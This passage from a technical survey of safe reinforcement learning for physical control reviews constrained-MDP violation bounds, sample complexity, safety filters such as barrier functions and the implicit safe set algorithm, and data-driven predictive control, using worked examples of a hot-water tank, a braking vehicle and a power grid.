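A learner without prior knowledge of the constraint can't keep every policy within the budget, so Ding and colleagues bound the total excess over all episodes. An episode is one run of fixed length, such as a day. The bound grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the total excess is 50 violations after 100 days, growth at this rate gives 500 after 10,000 days. The average excess falls from 0.5 to 0.05 violations a day, but the total keeps rising. The total is also net, so days below the budget cancel out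 days above it.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, remove the excess by assuming a strictly safe baseline policy, whose expected cost is known and below the budget. Suppose the old rule-based controller has an expected cost of 4 and the budget is 5. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs only the baseline at first, and records how often each action in each state leads to each next state.
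2. From these counts it computes a pessimistic cost for any policy, which is the estimated cost plus a margin for uncertainty. The margin shrinks as the counts grow.
3. It continues with the baseline until the baseline's own pessimistic cost falls below 4.5, halfway between its true cost and the budget.
4. From then on, it considers all policies with a pessimistic cost of at most 5 and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward. Optimistic estimates are higher for actions with little data, so the learner keeps trying new things.

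With high probability, the pessimistic cost is above the true cost, so every policy the learner runs, from the first episode to the last, has an expected cost within the budget. This is what "zero violation" means in the paper's title. The tank can still leave its limits, and the policy with one disaster in 1,000 runs would qualify under a budget of 1.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for cases where the engineer knows that a strictly safe policy exists and what its cost is, but doesn't know the policy itself. Early episodes violate the constraint, but the net excess over the cost limit stays below a fixed amount however long learning continues.

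The algorithm keeps a table with an entry for every state, which soon becomes impractical. Three temperature sensors with 40 one-degree levels each give 64,000 states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the table with $m$ known features of each state and action, and assumes that all transition probabilities are linear in these features. The learner searches for the smallest weight on safety that brings the pessimistic estimate within the budget, and runs the baseline if even the largest weight fails. Its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. Like the tabular algorithm, the method needs a strictly safe baseline. It also requires enough prior knowledge of the plant to choose features that describe it correctly.

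### How many days of data

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many episodes a learner needs to find a good policy from scratch. If the final policy may exceed the budget slightly, the number is about

$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

and if it may not exceed the budget at all, about

$$\frac{S A H^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

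$S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ now the number of steps in an episode. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is how far the policy's expected reward may fall short of the best possible. In the first case, it is also how far the policy's expected cost may exceed the budget. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, so their totals lie between 0 and $H$. The Slater constant $\zeta$ is the budget minus the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. Both expressions omit constant and logarithmic factors.

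Suppose a very coarse version of the tank has 100 states, 5 actions and one decision an hour, so a one-day episode has 24 steps. With $\varepsilon=1$, the first expression gives $100\times5\times24^3\approx6.9$ million episodes, which would take about 19,000 years at one episode a day. If the final policy must keep strictly to the budget and $\zeta=1$, the second expression gives about 4 billion episodes, or 11 million years.

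The stricter requirement multiplies the number of samples needed by a factor of $(H/\zeta)^2$. In the proof, the learner aims for a budget reduced by $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$ to be sure of meeting the true one. This margin is only 1/48 of a violation in the example. The learner has to estimate costs to about that accuracy, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the accuracy. It can't choose a wider margin, because that might sacrifice too much reward.

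Even the strict result covers only the policy that the algorithm returns. That policy is a mixture. At the start of each episode, it randomly picks one of the policies used during learning and follows it throughout. The mixture's average cost is within the budget, but some of its policies may exceed the budget on their own. The algorithm is also model-based in the textbook sense, because it estimates a table of transition probabilities and plans with it.

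These are worst-case figures. The first matches a known lower bound for learning without any constraint, so even without the constraint, no algorithm can do better on every problem of this size, up to constants and logarithms. In the hardest problems, each combination of state, action and hour has its own unrelated behaviour, so here there are 12,000 separate sets of probabilities to learn. A real tank is much more regular. It behaves almost the same at 61 °C as at 60 °C, and the physics is the same at noon as at midnight.

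The zero-violation methods also need long baseline periods in the worst case. With a baseline margin of $\xi$, the bound of Liu, Zhou and colleagues is about $H^4S^3A/\min(\xi,\xi^2)$ episodes in which the learner runs only the baseline. For the coarse tank with $\xi=1$, this is 1.7 trillion days. Kitamura and colleagues bound the baseline episodes by about $m^3H^4/\xi^2$, times a logarithm that grows slowly with the length of training. With ten features ($m=10$), this is around 330 million days before the logarithm. Both bounds are probably far from tight, but neither gives an operator a useful guarantee of when learning will bring a benefit.

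A simulator that computes one day of operation in a hundredth of a second gets through 6.9 million days in 19 hours. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) first train the learner on a family of simulated plants, where it may break limits. The learner then adapts to the real plant while keeping every policy within the budget.

The training phase produces a set of near-optimal policies for different members of the family, and one policy that is safe for every member. On the real plant, a measure of the family's variety replaces the factor $S\times A$ in the number of samples needed. This measure can be much smaller. If the simulated tanks differ only in their insulation and in how well the water mixes, the learner has to find out little more than which kind of tank it has. By contrast, an earlier model-free method by the same two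 researchers does not estimate the plant's dynamics but needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^6$. Halving the tolerance then takes 64 times as many samples, instead of four times.

The gain requires that the real plant come from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and that a single policy satisfy the constraint with some margin on all of them. Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method only in a small grid world, so its value for a real plant is still unknown.

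### Learning from a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, offer a partial answer that works with neural networks and continuous states. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a prior policy that is safe but performs modestly. It can come from a simulator or from recorded data. While a new policy runs the plant, SOOPER adds up the cost so far in the episode, written $c_{<t}$, and allows the next action only if

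$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

$Q$ is a pessimistic prediction of the cost if the plant takes this action and then follows the prior policy. Suppose the tank has a budget of 5 and has already used 2, with no discounting. SOOPER allows an action with a predicted further cost of 2.5, but switches to the prior policy if the prediction is 3.2.

SOOPER trains the new policy in a model learned from the plant's data. A simulated run ends whenever the prior policy would have to take over, and the new policy receives the reward that the prior policy would be expected to earn from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover when it can do better by itself. A bonus for visiting poorly known states improves the model, which makes the predictions less pessimistic and takeovers rarer.

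Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost is within the budget, and that the average shortfall in reward shrinks as learning continues. Tracking the cost during an episode helps prevent gradual overruns, because control can switch to the prior policy before the budget runs out. But the predicted future cost is an expectation, so it could stay within the budget even if the prior policy carries a small risk of disaster.

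The proof again assumes a good deal of prior knowledge: Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the complexity of the plant's dynamics, and uncertainty estimates that contain the true dynamics. The prior policy must be safe for every plant consistent with the initial knowledge. If the policy comes from a simulator, this requires a known upper limit on the simulator's error for each state and action.

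In practice, SOOPER uses the disagreement between several neural networks as its measure of uncertainty, without proof that this range contains the true behaviour. Wendl and colleagues tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to steer around three tyres, starting with a prior policy from a physics-based simulator. The reward roughly doubled, and the average cost over five repetitions stayed within the budget throughout learning. The car started afresh in every episode. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to learn from one uninterrupted run, which is how a heating network operates, since each day starts at the temperature at which the previous day ended.

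## Guarantees for every step: filters that override unsafe actions

SOOPER switches to its prior policy when the predicted cost of an episode gets too high. Safety filters also override the learned policy, but they enforce a hard constraint instead of a budget. They act before a violation becomes unavoidable, whereas the Darmstadt fallback controller takes over only after the tank has gone outside its limits.

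### Why the safe set is smaller than the permitted states

If a vehicle is driving straight at a wall and its only limit is that it must not touch the wall, every state with a positive distance $d$ is permitted. If it travels at $v=10$ m/s and its brakes can decelerate it at $b=5$ m/s², it needs $v^2/(2b)=10$ metres to stop. At 9 metres it is still in a permitted state, but no action can prevent a collision. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

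The invariant safe set excludes these states, from which failure is unavoidable. For the vehicle, it consists of all states with $d\ge v^2/(2b)$, because full braking from any of them stops the vehicle in time. This is the largest such set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that no fixed policy can avoid failure with certainty from a state outside the largest invariant safe set. A filter can use a smaller invariant set, which is just as safe but rules out some harmless actions.

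The filter predicts the next state for each action the policy proposes. If that state is outside the safe set, the filter substitutes a safe action, such as full braking. A vehicle that starts in the set stays in it as long as every prediction is correct. Both the set and the predictions come from a model of the vehicle.

### Three ways to build a filter

A barrier function $h(s)$ describes the set with a formula that is zero or positive inside it. For the vehicle, $h=d-v^2/(2b)$ is the distance left over after stopping. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, require that some action always satisfies

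$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(s_t),$$

with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. If $\eta=0.1$ and the vehicle has 30 metres to spare, it must still have at least 27 after the next step. The vehicle therefore slows down gradually as it approaches the edge of the set. The filter looks for the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies the inequality, which is a quick calculation if the action enters it linearly. The hard part is finding a valid $h$ in the first place.

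A predictive filter simulates the proposed action followed by a backup manoeuvre, and accepts the action if the simulated run stays within the limits and ends in a known safe state. It therefore doesn't need a formula for the whole safe set. Suppose the vehicle is 40 metres from the wall and the policy proposes to continue at 10 m/s for half a second. That leaves 35 metres, and braking takes 10 metres, so the filter accepts. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such filters by the states in which each does not override the controller. A controller that only stays within limits may not be useful, so *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds guarantees that the system also settles near its target.

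Reachability analysis computes the largest invariant set directly. It starts from a margin $g(s)$, such as the distance to the wall, and gives each state the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller does its best from then on. Without random disturbances, this value satisfies

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

At 10 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, the vehicle can stop with 20 metres to spare, so $V=20$. The safe set contains every state where $V$ is not negative. A computer can solve the equation on a grid of states, but Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous state variables. With 40 levels per variable, a six-variable grid has 4.1 billion cells.

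For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to estimate $V$ from simulated transitions. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) does this for a robot hand with a form of Q-learning, a standard model-free method. The guarantee no longer holds because the network makes errors, which can be largest where the filter needs accuracy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) explains that the network is often trained on runs of a cautious policy but then used to evaluate a task policy that visits other states. The robot-hand study reduces this mismatch by collecting training data with the filter on.

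Some filters also learn the simulator. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes filters that predict the next state with a learned model and switch to a safety policy when that state's estimated value falls below a threshold. An error in the prediction or the value can let an unsafe action through. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) notes that computed and learned value functions are both hard to adapt to differences between simulation and reality after deployment.

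*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists five conditions for its learned barrier to guarantee safety: the surroundings are static, the model is accurate, the full state is measured, the barrier satisfies its inequality, and the filter never relaxes that inequality. Even then, the guarantee covers only the predicted safe set. On a real ground robot, the barrier value briefly became negative, and an extra physical margin around the obstacles prevented a collision while the filter restored a positive value.

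### The implicit safe set algorithm

Zhao, He and Liu, in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (2021), use a simulator in place of equations. Their implicit safe set algorithm protects a robot that moves in a plane among round obstacles. The user's limit is a minimum distance $d_{min}$. From this, the algorithm builds a safety index for each obstacle,

$$\phi=\sigma+d_{min}^{\,n}-d^{\,n}-k\,\dot d ,$$

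and uses the largest of these values. Here $\dot d$ is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative when the robot approaches, and $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$ are positive constants. Positive values of $\phi$ mean danger, whereas positive values of the barrier function $h$ mean safety. The safe set contains the states with $\phi\le0$ and $d\ge d_{min}$.

With $n=1$ and a robot heading straight for the obstacle at speed $v$, $\phi\le0$ means $d\ge d_{min}+\sigma+kv$. The constant $k$ is then a time gap, like the two seconds drivers should keep behind the car in front. The index needs this speed term because braking changes the speed at once but the distance only later. In one unsafe state that Zhao and colleagues picked at random, no action reduced an index based on distance alone. With the speed term, some actions reduced the index, and their number grew with $k$.

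The design rule makes $k$ large enough that a safe action always exists:

$$\frac{n\,(\sigma+d_{min}^{\,n}+k\,v_{max})^{\frac{n-1}{n}}}{k}\le\frac{-a_{min}}{v_{max}} .$$

Here $v_{max}$ is the highest speed relative to the obstacle and $a_{min}$ is the strongest braking, written as a negative acceleration. For $n=1$, the rule becomes $k\ge v_{max}/|a_{min}|$. The vehicle from the first example has a top speed of 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs $k\ge2$ seconds. As it approaches the obstacle at speed $v$, the distance shrinks by $v$ metres per second, and it must brake at $v/k$ or harder to stop $\phi$ from rising. With $k=2$ seconds, the braking needed at top speed is 5 m/s², which is the vehicle's maximum.

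The index therefore requires a distance of at least 20 metres at 10 m/s, twice the actual stopping distance. Even this "model-free" algorithm needs the robot's top speed and braking strength before it starts, because the rule uses both.

While the robot is running, the algorithm accepts an action $u$ in state $x$ only if

$$\phi\big(f(x,u)\big)\le\max\{\phi(x)-\eta,\ 0\},$$

where $f$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state. The 2021 version sets $\eta=0$. An index at or below zero must then stay there, and a positive index must not rise. If the policy's proposal fails this test, the algorithm searches for a replacement:

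1. It picks several random directions in the space of actions, starting from the proposal.
2. It moves along each direction, doubling its step each time, until the simulator predicts an acceptable result. It drops directions that leave the actuators' range.
3. It repeatedly halves the interval between the last unacceptable action and the first acceptable one, until it has located the boundary closely enough.
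4. It applies the acceptable action closest to the proposal.

Suppose the policy proposes no braking, but the vehicle is at the edge of the set at 4.4 m/s and must brake at 2.2 m/s² or more. With a first step of 0.5, the search tries 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, and 3.5 is the first acceptable value. It then repeatedly halves the interval between 1.5 and 3.5, trying 2.5 (acceptable), 2.0 (too weak) and 2.25 (acceptable). If the search finds no acceptable action in any direction, the algorithm samples the whole action range on an increasingly fine grid until it finds one, then searches from there towards the proposal.

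Each trial requires one simulated step, and these steps took up about 98% of the filter's computing time. More directions gave better results. With three, the robot earned 74% of the reward it earned with ten.

The proof that the robot never leaves the safe set rests on four assumptions:

- The robot's states, acceleration and turning rate have bounds, and the acceleration and turning rate can both be zero.
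- For every combination of acceleration and turning rate within those bounds, some action produces it.
- The time between control steps is close to zero.
- At most one obstacle is critical at any moment.

The first two assumptions and the design rule ensure that an acceptable action exists in every state, and the search finds one after finitely many queries. The index $\phi$ therefore stays at or below zero. When the robot is exactly at the minimum distance, this implies $\dot d\ge\sigma/k>0$, so the robot must be moving away.

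How easy these assumptions are to meet depends on the machine, though Zhao and colleagues describe them as easy. A car's tyres share their grip between steering and braking, so full braking in a tight bend may be impossible. A robot in a narrow corridor has two critical obstacles at once. The dynamics must also be deterministic, with no random disturbances.

The longer 2024 version by Zhao and colleagues removes the assumption of a near-zero time step. In a small simulation with steps of 0.01 seconds, they ran a filter that assumed steps of 0.00001 seconds. The safety index jumped to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60, while a filter with the correct step length brought it steadily below zero. The new design rule sets $n=1$ and makes the margin $\sigma$ larger than the distance the robot can lose in one step, which is 2 metres at 10 m/s with steps of 0.2 seconds. It also uses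 a positive $\eta$ so that a robot that starts outside the safe set returns to it in finite time.

### Zero violations in Safety Gym

Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A small robot had to reach a goal or push a box to it while avoiding either forbidden areas on the ground (hazards) or solid pillars. They used eight environments, with one or four obstacles of two sizes, and five training runs for each method. They applied the filter to an ordinary learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, from the start of training.

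They compared it with the same learner without protection, a Lagrangian method, CPO, and a "safety layer" that corrects actions using a linear model learned from recorded data. The Lagrangian method and CPO had a cost budget of zero. The following figures, for four of the eight environments, give results at the end of training as multiples of the unprotected learner's:

| Environment | Cost: Lagrangian | Cost: CPO | Cost: safety layer | Cost: implicit safe set | Reward: implicit safe set |
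|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, one small hazard | 1.59 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Goal, four large hazards | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Goal, four large pillars | 0.11 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Push, four large hazards | 0.63 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 0 | 0.73 |

The implicit safe set algorithm had no safety violations in any of the eight environments, including during training. The other methods had violations in all eight, even with a violation budget of zero. With one small hazard, the Lagrangian method did worse than no protection. The algorithm also had no violations on a four-legged robot with 12 controls.

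On average over the eight environments, the algorithm earned 95% of the other three safe methods' average reward. The reported ± 9% is the standard deviation between environments, not the uncertainty of the average. Results for individual environments ranged from about 81%, in a pushing task, to 107%. The filter probably reduces reward more in pushing tasks because the robot has to manoeuvre around the box near hazards. Zhao and colleagues also found that a larger $k$ lowered the reward, and recommend the smallest value that the design rule allows.

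### A guarantee about the simulator

Safety Gym runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo. To check an action, the filter runs it in MuJoCo, reads the next state and restores the previous one. The robot acts in the same simulator, so every prediction is exact and the experiment doesn't test the filter with wrong predictions. The zero violations confirm that the search works, even with time steps that aren't close to zero.

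The safety layer's results suggest what can happen when the model is inexact. Its linear approximation fitted MuJoCo's dynamics poorly, and the layer's cost stayed between 69% and 108% of the unprotected learner's. These results don't isolate the effect of model error, because the safety layer also used the plain distance-based cost, for which a safe action may not exist.

An error in the simulator can cause a collision even when the filter's calculations are correct for the simulated vehicle. Suppose the simulated vehicle brakes at 5 m/s². At 10 m/s its exact stopping distance is 10 metres, so the filter starts to brake 10 metres from the wall. If the real brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 12.5 metres. A delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes respond adds another 2 metres, for a total of 14.5. The filter therefore acts 4.5 metres too late, and the vehicle hits the wall at 6 m/s.

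A cautious index doesn't necessarily solve the problem. With $k=2$, the implicit safe set algorithm intervenes at 20 metres (ignoring $d_{min}$ and $\sigma$), where even the weak brakes, fully applied, could stop the vehicle with room to spare. But the algorithm brakes only as hard as the simulator predicts is necessary, which is $v/2$. If the real brakes deliver 80% of that, the vehicle slows at $0.4v$ and would need 25 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 2 m/s. With $\eta=0$, the filter never corrects the growing error, because it only has to stop the predicted index from rising further.

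Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing the slow physics simulator with a faster learned model, and note that the filter would then have to account for the model's error. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) does this with a statistical model. The guarantee becomes weaker, because an index that is at or below zero now will stay there at the next step only with probability $1-\delta$. As with the tank, a small chance of failure per step can add up to a large one over a day.

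### What a perfect filter would cost

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not reduce performance in the long run, although engineers often assume it must because it prevents the learner from trying some actions. They define a perfect filter as one that always keeps the plant in the largest invariant safe set and never changes an action that would do so anyway. This makes it the least restrictive filter that can prevent every violation.

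The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that every run starts in the safe set, that the plant's behaviour doesn't change over time and that rewards are bounded. Under these assumptions, the plant stays safe throughout training, whatever actions the learner proposes. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. Finally, if the learned policy's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together achieve a reward within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy that never breaks a limit.

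The last part follows from comparing two Bellman equations. Let $F(s,a)$ be the filter's output and $A_{safe}(s)$ the set of safe actions. Then

$$\max_{a}\Big\{r\big(s,F(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}=\max_{a\in A_{safe}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\},$$

where $V$ is now the expected future reward and $s'$ on the left is the state after the filtered action. The filter turns every proposal into a safe action and can produce every safe action, so both sides choose the best option from the same set. The learner doesn't need to know about the filter, but the filter has to stay in place after training. The theorem also doesn't determine how long learning takes.

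The result helps to explain why the implicit safe set algorithm can lose reward. Its safe set is smaller than it could be. In the example, it keeps the vehicle 20 metres from the wall when 10 would be enough, which would reduce reward on a task that requires driving closer at full speed.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximations of a perfect filter in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. A simulated car had to reach a goal among four pillars, or drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. Both filters used a fallback policy learned by model-free reachability analysis:

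- The value-based filter overrode the task policy when a neural network's safety value fell too low.
- The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car could safely come to a stop.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task over five training runs. The value-based filter had some because of errors in its network, but fewer than CPO or an unfiltered learner. With either filter, the learner earned at least as much reward as these two methods in the same number of training steps. In the circle task, the rollout-based filter made learning faster and led to a higher final reward, probably because the car spent less training time on episodes that ended at the wall.

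These tests support the theorem, but training the filter's fallback policy took two million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the tasks. The violation counts cover only the task training, so they leave out any collisions during the fallback policy's training. Oh and colleagues also chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several on the test tasks and keeping the one with the best results.

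The theorem assumes a perfect filter, but building one is the difficult part for a real plant. It requires knowing which next states are possible after every action, and these can be computed exactly only for small systems with a known model. Learned approximations lose the guarantee, and simulated rollouts are only as reliable as the simulator. The rollout-based filter also relies on a safe state that the car can always hold, which is standing still. A power grid has no equivalent, since stopping it would cause a blackout.

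### Filters with a stated model

Some filters are "model-free" in another sense. *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (2021) calculates a safe velocity from simple geometry and relies on the robot's existing controller to achieve it. For an arm near a wall, the rule might limit the approach speed to $\alpha$ times the distance to the wall. With $\alpha=2$ per second, the arm may approach at up to 1 m/s from half a metre away, but only 0.2 m/s from ten centimetres.

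The method needs no model of the arm's masses and motors, but it assumes that the existing controller removes velocity errors at a certain rate, and the choice of $\alpha$ depends on this rate. Engineers often don't know the rate and have to tune $\alpha$ by hand, so Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, estimate it from data and add a statistical margin in case the controller is slower than estimated. In their tests, this kept the velocity of a UR5e industrial arm safe. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) extends model-free barrier functions to systems in which an action affects the limited quantity through more steps, as when a motor changes acceleration, then speed, then position.

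Cheng and colleagues state their model openly. They write the plant as

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t)+g(s_t)\,a_t+e(s_t),$$

where $f$ and $g$ form a rough model that the engineer supplies, and $e$ is its unknown error. The filter estimates $e$ from data as learning proceeds, together with a range of uncertainty. It then requires the barrier inequality to hold for the worst error within that range. If a suitable action always exists, the plant stays in the safe set with probability $1-\delta$.

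They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within one radian of upright. The filter's model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40% each. With the filter, the pendulum never left the safe region during training, while two ordinary learners violated the limit severely. In a second simulation, the filter controlled the fourth of five cars in a line, using a crude model of that car and an inaccurate model of its neighbours. The car kept the required two-metre distance throughout. Almost all trials without the filter had collisions.

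The pendulum test is stronger evidence than Safety Gym on model error, because the filter's model was wrong. But the error partly helped the filter. The effect of a torque depends on the mass times the square of the length, so the real pendulum responded about 2.7 times as strongly as the model predicted. A vehicle with weak brakes has the opposite error, because it responds less strongly than its model predicts. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the pendulum test either, since $e$ depends only on the state and a wrong mass also changes the effect of the action.

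Cheng and colleagues name another significant assumption, that someone has supplied a valid safe set. If the set is invalid, the filter may reach a state where no action satisfies the inequality. It then chooses the action that violates the inequality least, and the plant may leave the set by a limited amount.

Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, compute the safe set as well. Their plant is a power grid whose frequency must stay close to its nominal value, and their model is

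$$x_{t+1}=A\,x_t+B\,u_t+E\,w_t .$$

The state $x$ contains the generators' angles and frequency deviations, and $u$ is the power from controllable sources such as batteries. The disturbance $w$ covers changes in demand and uncontrolled generation, and may take any value within a stated range. An engineer can widen this range to include errors in the matrices $A$, $B$ and $E$, or the error from treating a nonlinear grid as linear.

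An optimisation program finds a large set of states and a simple linear controller $u=Kx$ that keeps the grid in this set under every allowed disturbance. The learned policy can then choose any action that also guarantees the grid stays in the set. Tabas and Zhang rescale the neural network's output so that every possible output corresponds to a safe action, which leaves no unsafe proposals to correct. Suppose the linear controller would supply 10 megawatts and the safe range is from −10 to 40. An output of 0 then means 10 megawatts, an output of 0.5 means 25, and an output of 1 means 40. The rescaling requires no search or optimisation while the grid is running.

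In a simulated grid with three generators, three controllable sources and three loads, the learned policy cost less to run than the linear controller and kept the generators' angles within the limit of 0.1 radians. A comparison policy, trained with a penalty for violations instead, broke the limit early in training and later kept to it. It broke the limit again in testing under new disturbances, even though the simulator had not changed.

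The same approach would fix the braking filter. If the engineer states that the brakes achieve at least 4 m/s² and respond within 0.2 seconds, the safe set becomes $d\ge v^2/8+0.2\,v$, which is 14.5 metres at 10 m/s. A vehicle with better brakes then stops up to 4.5 metres earlier than necessary. A test engineer can check both brake limits on a track, and the guarantee holds for any vehicle that meets them. It no longer holds on an icy road, where braking falls below 4 m/s².

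## Guarantees computed from recorded plant data

Tabas and Zhang's grid controller needs three matrices that describe the grid, and an engineer may not have them. The engineer can instead record what the plant does and compute predictions and safety margins from the recording. Data alone can't rule out every possible plant that would behave dangerously, so these methods also make a general assumption about the plant, such as linearity or smoothness. They still learn a model of the plant, but it contains no specific knowledge of heat, water or electricity.

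### One recording of a linear plant

In a linear plant, doubling every input doubles the response, and the response to two inputs applied together is the sum of the responses to each. A single recording of such a plant can contain enough information to determine every response the plant can produce. This result is known as *Willems' fundamental lemma*, which *Behavioral Theory for Stochastic Systems* (2022) traces to a 2005 paper by Willems and colleagues.

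The hot-water tank shows how this works. Let $u$ be the heat supplied minus the heat lost or drawn, in units of 100 kilowatts, and $y$ the water's temperature above 70 °C. An engineer adds 100 kilowatts for one control step and otherwise keeps the heat balanced:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $y$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The next task is to cut the recording into overlapping windows of two steps and write each window as a column:

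$$\begin{bmatrix} 0&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&1.4\\ 1&1&1.4&1.4 \end{bmatrix}$$

The top two rows contain the heat and the bottom two the temperature. Each pair is a Hankel matrix, meaning that its columns are overlapping windows of one sequence. Suppose the tank is now at 75 °C and receives 200 extra kilowatts for one step. Three times the first column plus twice the third gives $(2, 0, 5, 5.8)$, so the tank will reach 75.8 °C. This calculation doesn't require the tank's volume or the heat capacity of water.

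The lemma covers any linear plant with $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs that is controllable, which means that the inputs can steer it to any state. A sequence of $L$ inputs $\bar u$ and outputs $\bar y$ is possible on this plant if and only if some weights $\alpha$ satisfy

$$\begin{bmatrix} H_L(u)\\ H_L(y)\end{bmatrix}\alpha=\begin{bmatrix}\bar u\\ \bar y\end{bmatrix},$$

where $H_L$ is the Hankel matrix with windows of $L$ steps. The recorded input must be persistently exciting of order $n+L$. This means that no row of its Hankel matrix with windows of $n+L$ steps is a weighted sum of the other rows. Constant heat fails this test because all the rows are identical.

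That matrix has $m(n+L)$ rows and $T-(n+L)+1$ columns, where $T$ is now the number of samples. It needs at least as many columns as rows, so

$$T\ge(m+1)(L+n)-1 .$$

The small example needs five samples. A plant with two inputs, four state variables and windows of 20 steps needs 71 samples, which take about 3.6 hours to record at one every 180 seconds.

In *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025) prove that no weaker condition on the input works for every controllable plant. For any input that isn't exciting enough, they construct a plant whose recording misses some of its behaviour. A shorter experiment can still be enough for a particular plant, for instance if the engineer chooses each input after seeing the previous outputs.

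Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that exciting the plant may conflict with its safety limits. They describe two ways to reduce the problem. An engineer can combine several short recordings, or take existing data and check the rank of the combined matrix (the number of its independent rows). If the windows are long enough, the data are sufficient exactly when the rank is $mL+n$. The example passes with a rank of 3, but the check requires knowing $n$.

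### Predictive control without equations

Data-enabled predictive control (DeePC) is model predictive control that uses the recording instead of equations. At each control step, it searches for weights $\alpha$ that make the first part of the resulting window match the latest measurements, which determines the plant's present state. The rest of the window is the plan, which must minimize the objective function while staying within the limits.

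The window has to cover both the past steps the controller matches and the future steps it plans. If the tank controller matches four past steps and plans one hour ahead (20 steps), $L$ is 24 and the minimum recording grows to 83 samples, or just over four hours.

*On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (2021) shows that this method is equivalent to ordinary model predictive control when the data are exact and the plant is linear. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019) describes the recording as a replacement for a parametric description of the plant. The recording is thus a model in a different format. As with predictive filters, a hard guarantee requires each plan to end in a known safe state.

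Measurement noise weakens the guarantee considerably. Suppose the last sensor reading in the example is 1.5 instead of 1.4. The fourth column minus 1.4 times the first is then $(0,0,0,0.1)$, a tank that warms by 0.1 °C without any heat. Multiplying this by −100 gives a tank that cools by 10 °C in three minutes with zero input, and an optimiser trying to cool the tank with little input would use it. *Robust Fundamental Lemma for Data-driven Control* (2022) notes that even small noise can give the matrix full rank, so that every sequence appears possible.

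DeePC therefore adds a penalty on large weights and allows small mismatches with the measurements. The engineer must tune both, and the size of the prediction error depends on the noise. Stronger excitation also helps because the plant's response then stands out from the noise, but it moves the tank closer to its limits.

Linearity is fairly easy to test. An engineer can apply pulses of 100 and 200 kilowatts at 60 °C and at 80 °C, and check that doubling the pulse doubles the response and that the starting temperature doesn't affect it. A boiler that only switches between fixed settings or needs several minutes to start can fail this test. Tests up to 80 °C also can't rule out a relief valve that opens at 84 °C. Schoellig and colleagues describe versions of the lemma for some nonlinear plants, but these often require the engineer to supply the form of the nonlinear terms, which takes some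 knowledge of the physics.

### Error bounds for smooth plants

Many plants are nonlinear, but their behaviour changes gradually from one state to the next. A Gaussian process uses this to predict the result of any action $u$ in any state $x$. From recorded transitions and a kernel, a formula for how closely the plant's responses in two situations are related, it computes a prediction $\mu(x,u)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x,u)$ that measures the prediction's uncertainty. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance from them.

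Safety proofs need a bound that holds for all states and actions at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

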